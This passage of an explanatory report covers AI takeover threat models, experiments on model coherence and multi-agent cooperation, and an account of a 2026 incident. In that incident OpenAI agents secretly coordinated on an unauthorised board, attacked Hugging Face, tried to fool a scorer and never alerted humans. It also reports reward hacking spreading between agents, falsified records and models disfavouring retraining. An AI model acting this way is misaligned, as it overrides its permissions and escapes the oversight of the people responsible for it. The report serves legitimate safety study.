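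The dependence argument also works only if the AI cares about its own future. An AI with only short-term goals might destroy the industry that sustains it. AI Impacts replies that such an AI would have less reason to seek power over humanity, but people do sometimes kill others and then themselves.

### How soon AI could do without people

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes marking the end of this dependence at the point when a population of AIs could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. These AIs would have to run mines, factories and power stations as well as computers. In January 2026 she thought this plausible within five to ten years.

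*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra, who works at METR, and Timothy Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots. Cotra thinks AI is more likely than not to stop needing humans within ten years. Lee puts the chance of this happening within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

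Part of their disagreement is about what holds robots back. Cotra noted that manufacturers were already producing thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and she thought software limited the robots more than hardware did. If she is right, better AI could make existing designs much more useful. Lee thought robots' hands were far less capable than human hands, and that robots cost too much and broke down too often. He had seen a delivery robot that seemed ready to spread everywhere, but it had not done so six years later.

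The timing also depends on how many robots the AIs would need and how long each one would last. If factories made 10,000 robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made a million by the end of the seventh year and 100 million by the end of the fourteenth. If each robot lasted only a week, there would not be 100 million in working order until about the twentieth year. People who expect the same growth in production can therefore disagree by more than a decade about when the AIs would have enough robots.

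A lack of knowledge could be another obstacle. Lee suggests that if every worker in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact. Cotra expects companies to train AIs in these workers' skills because automating them would be profitable, and thinks that more intelligent AIs could relearn the rest by trial and error. She also thinks very intelligent AIs might avoid the need for humanoid robots by inventing tiny self-replicating machines based partly on biology. Lee thinks that might also take decades.

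An AI could stop needing most people long before it could do without human labour entirely. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes the decisions and workers with cameras and earpieces follow its instructions. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace people completely, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. He estimates that such a society would need tens of millions of workers, while Cotra suggests that thousands might be enough. Even 50 million workers would be only about 0.6% of humanity.

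An AI might also gain physical reach suddenly. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots could be one software update away from serving a hostile AI. In the same paper, RAND expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and considers existing security practices useful if manufacturers and owners apply them properly. With those practices in place, an AI would have to break into the robots before it could use them.

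### Severity in three settings

The same misaligned goals could lead to very different death tolls, depending on how the AI side is organised.

| | One overwhelming AI | United AIs of about human strength | Several rival AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main cause of death** | Whatever the AI does with its power | The war, including human countermeasures | Fighting between AIs, and competition for resources |
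| **Main protection for humans** | The AI's motives | The AIs' need for human industry, and their risk of defeat | AIs that gain from keeping people alive |
| **Extinction** | Easy to cause, even as a side effect | Difficult during the war, easier after an AI victory | Possible even if no AI wants it |

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* assumes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power. It estimates that about half of all people would then die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. Most of the extinction risk, about 15 percentage points, comes from AI industry expanding until humans can no longer live on Earth. The takeover itself adds about 5 points, and AIs that want to kill people add about 4. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* likewise put the chance that a takeover would kill billions nearer to 50% than to 99%.

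These estimates depend mostly on whether the AI would care about humans at all. According to Redwood Research, keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even very slight concern for humans might save them. Redwood Research puts the chance of at least slight concern at about 85%, and the chance that an AI with such concern would still fail to protect people at about 20%. Together these give a roughly 70% chance that the AI protects people. One reader put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10–15%, which would lower the chance of protection to around 10%. Better evidence about power stations, robots or human defences could not settle this disagreement, because both estimates are about an AI that already has all the power and has therefore overcome those obstacles.

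How much power each assumes the AI has also explains why Redwood Research thinks extinction could be a side effect, while RAND thought it would have to be deliberate. In RAND's scenarios, the AI still has to work through human industry and hide from human monitors. In Redwood Research's, nobody could stop the AI from building factories until the oceans boiled.

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) define AGI as an AI much better than humans at virtually all intellectual work, and stipulate that it could dominate humanity. This suits their comparison of the danger of a misaligned AGI with the danger of people misusing an aligned one, but it removes most of RAND's requirements. An AI that can dominate everyone can control the physical systems it needs, has little reason to hide, and can either replace human workers or compel them to work. The number of people who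 die then depends only on its aims or those of its owners.

Cotra instead bases her case for AIs' overwhelming power on a forecast. She argues that once AIs are better than humans at all physical work, every country will rely on an automated military, and AIs could easily take over if they wanted to. She expects this to happen well after AIs become barely able to sustain themselves. Her argument therefore leaves open how deadly a conflict would be in the years before, when AIs might be strong enough to fight but still need people.

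A united AI side of about human strength, like the one in Goldstein's bargaining model, could lose. Redwood Research suggests that weaker AIs might kill a larger share of people, because they would be less sure of winning otherwise. Human defences would also do harm. Vermeer has assessed ways to fight a rogue AI, including shutting down the internet and damaging electronics with a high-altitude nuclear explosion. Both could disable services that people need to survive, and neither would be certain to stop the AI. The AIs would find it difficult to cause human extinction while they still depended on human industry, but if they won, they could then build their own and become overwhelmingly powerful.

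With several rival AIs, people could die even if every AI would prefer to spare them. If protecting humans slowed an AI's growth so that it shrank by 5% a year relative to a rival that started at the same size and ignored humans, it would be half the rival's size after about 14 years. An AI that feared conquest might therefore stop protecting people. If all the AIs agreed to share the burden, none would fall behind, so unity could reduce the number of deaths even though it makes a takeover easier. Redwood Research adds that having many rogue AIs makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from killing on a massive scale. But rivalry can also protect people if each AI needs human workers or allies and is strong enough to defend them.

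Which setting looks worst depends on how severity is measured. Suppose a single AI has a 5% chance of taking over and, if it does, is equally likely to kill everyone or nobody. In another setting, rival AIs have a 50% chance of fighting a war that kills a tenth of humanity. With a population of 8 billion, the expected death toll is 200 million for the single AI and 400 million for the rival AIs, but only the single AI could cause extinction. A government trying to save as many living people as possible would worry more about the war, while one that cared most about future generations might worry more about the takeover.

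## Experiments on coherence and cooperation in AI models

An AI that tried to take control would have to keep the same aim through a long plan, and if it needed allies, it would have to work well with them. Researchers have tested language models for both abilities, mostly on harmless tasks and often using models that have since been replaced.

### Consistent preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's choices fit a utility function. They collected 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models two events at a time and asked each model which it preferred, with only "A" or "B" allowed as a reply. Because a model might favour whichever option comes first, they asked each question in both orders and combined many answers.

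One test looked for cycles in models' preferences (X over Y, Y over Z, but Z over X), which no utility function can represent. Three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a model that answered at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time.

Larger models also valued gambles more consistently, placing a value on each gamble that was closer to the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. In 20 further scenarios, one situation changed the probability of a later one, and larger models tended to value the earlier situation as a means to the later one. This pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, which suggests the models were responding to cause and effect.

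A model can rank outcomes consistently without planning to bring any of them about. The study came closer to testing behaviour by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. The utilities therefore predicted most of these choices, but the models only had to write an answer, and their answers had no consequences for them.

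The content of the preferences gives mixed evidence about takeover. Larger models generally disliked outcomes in which an AI gained power by force, though a few capable models did not. Larger models also disliked future changes to their own values more strongly, which could give them a reason to resist retraining. Mazeika and colleagues point out that this finding doesn't show that today's models resist it.

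### Systematic and random error

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether models fail in the same way each time. A model that always errs in one direction may be pursuing the wrong goal, but if its errors vary between attempts, it is hard to say that it is pursuing any goal.

Suppose an office asks two AI agents to order 10 boxes of paper a month. Over four months, they place these orders.

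| | Orders | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 13, 15, 13, 15 | 14 | 16 | 1 | 17 | 6% |
| **Agent B** | 7, 15, 7, 15 | 11 | 1 | 16 | 17 | 94% |

The bias is the gap between the agent's average order and the correct order, so A's bias is 4 and its square is 16. The variance is the average squared distance between the agent's orders and its own average. The squared bias and the variance add up to the average squared error. Both agents miss by three boxes half the time and five boxes the other half, so their total error is the same. But A always orders too much, as it would if it wanted a large stock of paper, while B orders too little in some months and too much in others. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

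The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of the open model Qwen3 on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. Each model usually tried each question at least 30 times. For multiple-choice questions, they used a similar split based on the probabilities the model gave each answer.

The random share rose when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When the researchers compared attempts at the same question, the longer ones had a larger random share and about the same accuracy, so the rise does not simply reflect harder questions taking longer.

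Model size had a less regular effect. As Qwen3 models grew, the random share fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose noisily on the hardest ones. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

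Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would make a planned takeover less likely, though an accident in a power grid or a weapons system could still kill many people.

However, a larger model can behave less erratically even if a larger share of its error is random. For example, if a small model has a total error of 20, of which 10 is random, and a large model has a total error of 5, of which 4 is random, the random share rises from 50% to 80% while the amount of random error falls from 10 to 4.

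The choice of tasks is a bigger limitation. Every task used to measure bias had a known right answer, and the researchers believed that the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry that bias would dominate if developers rewarded the wrong thing, because a more capable model would then pursue the wrong target more accurately. Many takeover scenarios involve this kind of mistaken reward.

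### Stable aims and unreliable plans

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues asked models for one-letter answers and combined many of them, which removes much of the random variation that Hägele and colleagues measured. The random share was also lowest when models reasoned briefly. A model could have stable preferences but carry out plans unreliably, just as a chess player can want to win every game and still make random mistakes in long ones.

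This unreliability protects people less if the AI can repair its mistakes. If a plan has 200 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of a mistake that would ruin the plan, the plan succeeds 13% of the time. If the AI notices and repairs nine out of ten of these mistakes, it succeeds 82% of the time. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so their results are weak evidence about how often models from late 2026 make or repair such mistakes.

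Averaging the answers of several copies of a model can also reduce their random errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers from up to 32 attempts by o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while the bias stayed the same. In the office example, if 16 copies of Agent B each proposed a number and the office ordered the average, the variance would fall from 16 to 1 and the total error from 17 to 2, half of which would be systematic. A group of erratic copies could therefore pursue an aim more steadily than any one of them. Averaging works for answers and plans, but Hägele and colleagues note that it is often impractical for actions in the world, because an agent usually can't reset the world and try again.

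### When a team beats a single agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team design. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave single agents and teams the same tools and total computing budget. In one team design, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the others, one agent directed the rest, the agents debated as equals, or the team combined the two approaches.

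The table compares the average scores of the best and worst team designs with a single agent's. The changes are relative, so a rise from 35% to 63% counts as +81%.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
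| Programming | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Averaged over all tasks and designs, teams of agents did 0.3% worse than single agents. Teams did well at financial analysis because the work divides naturally. One agent can read the news and regulations, another can read the company's filings, and a third can study its operations. In the video game Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the materials into place and made it. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although the agent making the wall could have checked both itself. The messages between the agents used up the budget.

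Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This was the study's most robust result. The figures for programming and command-line tasks are less certain, because the researchers used only 20 problems for each.

Kim and colleagues kept the budget fixed, and dividing a fixed budget among several agents often wastes part of it. But an AI that copied itself onto stolen computers would gain computing power with every copy. A thousand copies could be far stronger than one even if they wasted half their effort messaging each other. Kim and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence about whether more copies would be more dangerous. It does suggest that copies would add less to a plan whose steps must happen in order than to one that divides into many separate jobs.

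The largest teams in the study had nine agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes a similar limit in building applications, where the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that each agent processed was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. Token use is a measure of cost, so a larger team might still be worth paying for. OpenAI's use of about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem shows that much larger groups can be useful when the work suits them.

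Kim and colleagues also tested teams that mixed stronger and weaker models on web research. When one agent directed the others, mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. When the agents debated as peers, mixed teams scored 2 points higher. The first result may only reflect the weaker models' lower ability, so it isn't good evidence that copies of one model work together better than different models do. A fairer test would compare teams of copies with mixed teams of equally capable models.

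### Why teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) examined more than 1,600 records of work by seven multi-agent systems, which failed between 41% and 86.7% of the time. About 32% of the failures it identified fell under "inter-agent misalignment", which here means trouble working together, such as ignoring what another agent has said, and doesn't imply that the agents had different goals. Most of the systems ran on GPT-4o or other models of its time, so the failure rates are now mainly of historical interest.

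Some of these problems continued in 2026. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,211 failed runs in medicine, coding, finance and other areas. The agents mainly had trouble correcting errors and reaching decisions, and many of these problems appeared only after they had seen one another's answers. Some teams agreed too early or dropped a correct answer that only a minority supported. The study covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often teams fail or whether they have improved.

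When a team of agents tends to ignore the minority, it gets worse at diagnosing patients, but a harmful plan could become more stable. If one agent in ten objected, the other nine might carry on. The objection would protect people only if the agent could report it to someone outside the team.

These experiments also measure how well agents cooperate when people assign them a team and a task, not whether agents would choose to cooperate for purposes of their own. However, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that some OpenAI agents organised themselves without permission in July 2026.

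### Cheating that spreads between agents

AIs can also come to behave alike by imitation, without a plan or a shared goal. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. Vaid registered the experiments in advance, which makes it harder to report only the striking results.

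When Vaid told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. In one experiment, 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. The cheating also carried over to a new problem where agents saw no earlier work. On that problem, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one.

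Vaid then connected agents in networks of 256. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If each cheating agent could influence three new neighbours, each with a 44% chance of copying it, it would lead 1.3 others to cheat on average, and cheating would spread. With two new neighbours, the average would be 0.88, and cheating would die out. Real networks are more complicated, because an agent may have several cheating neighbours at once, but the arrangement of a network could matter as much as the honesty of its members.

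This result is evidence of correlated failures, like those in Christiano's scenario, more than of AIs acting as a single agent. The agents copied a shortcut, and none of them needed to want the others to succeed. Imitation could still make a catastrophe more likely if the shortcut was dangerous and thousands of agents could see it. Rejecting a bad action may also be a weaker safeguard, because other agents could still copy it. Hiding rejected work from the rest of the team might help more than labelling it as rejected.

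### Do models favour their own copies?

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether AI models prefer events that produce AIs like themselves. Some of the events described an AI being replicated, with copies that resembled it to different degrees. The researchers gave an event a high score if it produced many similar AIs, then compared the scores with each model's preferences. The correlation was moderate for most models and above 0.5 for some. A correlation of 0.5 means that the score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in preferences, so other considerations mattered more.

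GPT-4o's choices across many separate comparisons also implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. The same model could deny, when asked directly, that it valued lives in some countries more than lives in others. It is unclear whether a model would give up anything to act on such preferences.

Games can test whether a model favours copies of itself, if the experimenter separates favouritism from prediction. In a prisoner's dilemma, a model might cooperate more with a copy because it likes copies, or because it expects a copy to choose as it does. To tell these apart, an experimenter could let the model divide 10 units between itself and a partner that has no say. A model that gave 3 units to a stranger and 5 to a copy would be showing favouritism, since the copy could do nothing in return. The experimenter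 would also need to check that the model believed it was dealing with a copy.

Tests in which another model faces deletion need similar care. Suppose a model grades a second model, which will be deleted if the grade is low. An inflated grade could show loyalty to AIs, but a model might also be lenient towards a human employee who was about to be fired. The experimenter could compare the grades a model gives to identical work from a copy of itself, a competitor's model and a person, with and without the threat. If only copies received higher grades under threat, that would support the assumption that instances of one model would protect one another. Leniency towards all three would point to a general reluctance to cause harm.

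The difference matters when companies use AIs to monitor other AIs. If a model favours only its own copies, a company could use a competitor's model as the monitor. If the model favours all AIs, changing the monitor would help less.

### From 0.8% to 62.8%

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published test results showing that AI models differ widely in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios covered 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

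| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is too large for that. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so knowing which company made a model isn't enough to predict how it will behave.

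The ranking of models changes with the kind of failure, so a model can be safer than its competitors in one respect and more dangerous in another. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions that attackers had hidden in the material the models read.

Instructions also affect how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Under the ordinary instructions, all but one model cheated. The overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, although four models cheated more when told not to. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives only lower-bound estimates of cheating, because the AI that checked the Institute's records may have missed some cases.

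Cheating on office work may be connected to seeking power. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misaligned behaviour. However, a model that takes shortcuts on office work may not seek power, and a cheating rate does not measure the probability of takeover.

Such large differences make it risky to describe all AIs with one average. Suppose 90% of agents run on a model that cheats on 1% of tasks, and 10% run on a model that cheats on 60%. The overall rate is 6.9%, far from either model's rate, and the less common model does 87% of the cheating. Replacing that model would solve most of the problem, but an analyst who treated all the agents as one type would miss this.

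Variety among AI models should lower the estimated likelihood of any catastrophe that requires all of them to take part, since some may refuse or report the others. It does less to prevent a disaster that one reckless model could cause alone, because the risk then depends mostly on the worst model that people give enough power to cause it. Variety among models also doesn't make copies of the same model less likely to cooperate with each other.

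Mazeika and colleagues found that models' stated preferences became more alike as the models grew more capable, probably because developers train them on much of the same data. Gray Swan's results show that capable models can still behave very differently. But Gray Swan tested each model separately, and Vaid found that agents that rarely cheat alone often cheat after seeing a teammate do it. A model that behaved well in Gray Swan's tests might therefore behave much worse in a team with one that behaved badly.

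## AI agents that organised themselves in 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began exchanging messages on a board they had set up without permission. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. OpenAI released a technical report the same day, August 26, and summarises it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

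### Impossible tasks and a message board

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. The test's makers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible because the specified weakness doesn't lead to the flag. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release, and 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

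Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a service they all used. On the evening of July 8, one of them left a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours of the first message, the agents also knew how to work out the flag for any task, which would have been enough to pass. But they had read the research paper about the test, and they believed an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. The agents spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn more about the scorer, and would probably have had no reason to attack if they had known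 they could already pass.

According to OpenAI, the agents gained control of dozens of Hugging Face's server processes and downloaded four private collections of source code.

### How the agents organised

About ten hours after the board began, a second agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder chose it as a successor because it had enough budget left to take over the research, and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The second agent then began to assign work to others.

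This organiser sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 20% of all assignments on July 9, about 5% by July 11, and roughly 10% over the periods when it was active. Its influence went further because agents passed parts of their work on to others. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had at some point received an assignment that traced back to it.

Even so, about nine in ten assignments came from other agents. The investigators' analysis identified eleven main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face, and the organiser was not among them. Some agents searched for passwords and other credentials, some looked for weaknesses, and some focused on communication. Recruiters found volunteers for risky experiments. Shared resources had "owners", who could tell other agents to wait, and an agent with a risky plan often posted it first so that others could veto it.

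Most of the messaging was less like a chain of command. Wijk and colleagues sorted the messages with automatic rules and got these totals for July 7–13.

| Kind of message | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information or ideas | 37,386 | 50% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 26% |
| Results | 6,716 | 9% |
| Files | 5,161 | 7% |
| Coordination, such as assignments and holds | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 | 4% |

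By this count, the board resembled an online forum for programmers more than an army. But the sorting was rough, and one assignment can direct many hours of work, so the 5% probably understates the coordinators' influence.

The agents also copied useful habits from one another. At least two agents independently created personal mailboxes. The first mailbox never received a message, but other agents copied the second, including one that did so about seven minutes after another agent had set one up.

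### Agents that risked their own tasks

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some goals that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. One reason is that some experiments could help only other agents. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not use what its submission revealed about the scorer. Some agents arranged for that information to reach the board after they stopped. Others tried experiments that could make their own task impossible to finish, and several ended their runs early as a result.

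Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents free-riding by leaving such sacrifices to others, as a selfish AI would, and very few agents traded help for help. Recruiters did apply pressure. When one volunteer asked for a delay, another agent replied that the volunteer's task was already lost, while the experiment's result "saves hundreds".

However, the agents often sacrificed little. Many had already worked out a flag by cheating and believed the scorer would fail them whatever they did next. If such an agent thought it had a 2% chance of passing, it risked very little by helping hundreds of others. Cotra discussed this objection with Dwarkesh Patel in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*. She described an agent that took on a risky experiment despite having a very large budget left, but that agent also thought its chance of passing might be close to zero.

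By contrast, the agent that first proposed collecting information about the scorer had planned an ambitious experiment of its own but removed its preparations minutes before submitting. It had estimated that the experiment had more than a 10% chance of ruining its task and would add little to what the group knew. These cases show that agents would give up a small chance of success to help the group, but they are much weaker evidence that an agent would give up a task it expected to complete.

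### Conflicts, mistakes and refusals

The main organiser complained of "too many duplicate efforts". OpenAI quotes an agent whose work was stuck in a queue because another agent kept adding to the queue and ignored requests to pause. A different agent told everyone to wait, then found that someone had changed shared code anyway. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied.

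Anyone could post under any name, and on July 13 one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that nobody wanted. The agents responded by adding digital signatures, which let a reader check that a message came from the agent named on it. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

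The agents could also adopt one another's mistakes. Agents noticed that their computers sometimes restarted, and they claimed, on very little evidence, to have found patterns in the timing. One forecast led other agents to rush an experiment before a wave of restarts that never came.

Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never joined the board. The 1,200 that joined were 6% of the total if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, or 2.4% if it launched 50,000. These percentages are weak evidence of how many would have refused, because most of the others probably never found the board. Agents that did find it were much more united. Of 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack, more than 90% took part in it, although some may have done so only briefly.

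A few agents refused. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, and OpenAI quotes others that called the activity unethical and left. Some agents objected only to particular tactics. When one asked whether to email the owner of a private dataset to request access, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first dropped it. Many more agents noticed that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway.

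No agent told a human. An AI search of the records found between three and six agents that considered it, and none that tried. If 1,200 agents had decided independently, each with even a 1% chance of reporting, at least one would almost certainly have done so. Either the chance was much lower or the agents tended to decide alike. Some thought that reporting was not their job, and others saw no obvious way to do it. Giving them a simple way to contact a human might have changed the result, so their silence doesn't show that they were loyal to one another.

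The board also had no agent that could have made a deal with OpenAI on behalf of all the others and enforced it, which bargaining models of war require. Humans might have found it easier to break up the group than to bargain with it.

### When the coordinators stopped

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running together. By early that day, all eleven main coordinators of the attack had stopped. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended these runs, because the agents had not discussed running out of budget, but the cause is unknown. Activity then fell sharply, well before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

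This is not clear evidence that the group depended on its coordinators, because many ordinary members disappeared with them. The attack had also produced little useful for fooling the scorer, so the remaining agents had less reason to continue. To measure how much the coordinators mattered, a researcher would have to stop only the coordinators in one group and the same number of ordinary members in another.

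The group also partly recovered. On July 13 another agent became an important coordinator, and the agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems. A later wave of agents found the board and adopted the signatures. OpenAI says that on July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the service that had hosted the board. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that these later agents seem to have completed a project the first group had failed to finish.

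Stopping every agent may therefore not end such a group, because new agents can continue from the notes. OpenAI cleared an earlier board when it rebuilt the service in early July, and agents had a new one within days.

### Why they worked together

Most of the agents were copies of one model, which may have helped them understand one another. Wijk and colleagues saw agents respond correctly to messages that seemed far too short to make sense, perhaps because similar models working on similar tasks fill in the gaps in the same way. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and the agents of July 19 ran on a third model, so shared weights were not necessary for taking part. All three models came from OpenAI, so the incident can't show whether a competitor's model would have joined.

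OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. A general way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent with such a task, and one agent's success did not hurt the others. If OpenAI had rewarded only the ten best agents, sharing a discovery would have lowered an agent's own chance of a reward, and the agents might have shared less.

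OpenAI had trained the experimental model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Some of that training took place while an earlier unauthorised board existed, from May onwards. When the company later reviewed one training run, it found the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, had risen sharply. OpenAI believes the habit spread from exercises in which agents were supposed to work together.

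**A tendency to help or obey other agents.** Many agents wrote that they wanted to help their "peers" or the "collective", even when this would not benefit their own task. Some also readily followed other agents' instructions. One agent held back from running its code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no permission. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. An agent that obeys other agents can look loyal to a group without caring whether the group succeeds.

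The agents' stated motives suggest that the shared problem mattered most. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, 25 as having an assignment and 21 as wanting to help others. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully.

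The incident combined all of these conditions, so it can't show which were necessary. An experimenter could change one condition at a time, for example by giving copies of the same model tasks they could solve, or giving the same impossible tasks to models from different companies. Nobody outside OpenAI can run this test on the model that led the attack, because OpenAI cut off outside access to it after the incident, so Wijk and colleagues could not query it.

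If the shared problem was the main cause, AIs from different companies might unite just as readily when they face the same obstacle, and might separate again once the obstacle is gone. If training was the main cause, developers could reduce the danger by changing how they teach agents to cooperate.

### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI chose the dates the outside investigation covered, June 26 to July 13, and agreed on its seven questions with the investigators, Wijk and colleagues. Nearly all the records the investigators read were from July 7 or later. They did not study how the behaviour had developed during training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. Their scope also excluded the days after July 13, when agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.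 OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say they point out any removal that was important to their conclusions.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 agent records, many of them millions of tokens long. This was too much for people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They warn that these AI analysts made mistakes and may "exaggerate the impressiveness and coordination of agent activities". They found no case of the analysts misleading them on purpose, but can't rule it out. At least 7% of the records contained entries that the agents had falsified, but all the falsifications they found were small and obvious tests.

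The number of agents and messages is probably about right. To check whether the records were complete, an AI analyst looked for the source of 100 randomly chosen messages. It found the exact action that produced 93 of them and linked 6 more to an agent or an agent's program. The organiser's 10% share of assignments is less certain, because the estimate compares counts from two different classification methods. The descriptions of teams, roles and plans, which are the main evidence that the agents acted as a group, depend most on the AI analysts' summaries.

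Wijk and colleagues also mention reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards, but don't say how large or well organised these groups of agents were.

### Ten thousand agents with permission

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, their combined running time was about 100 years.

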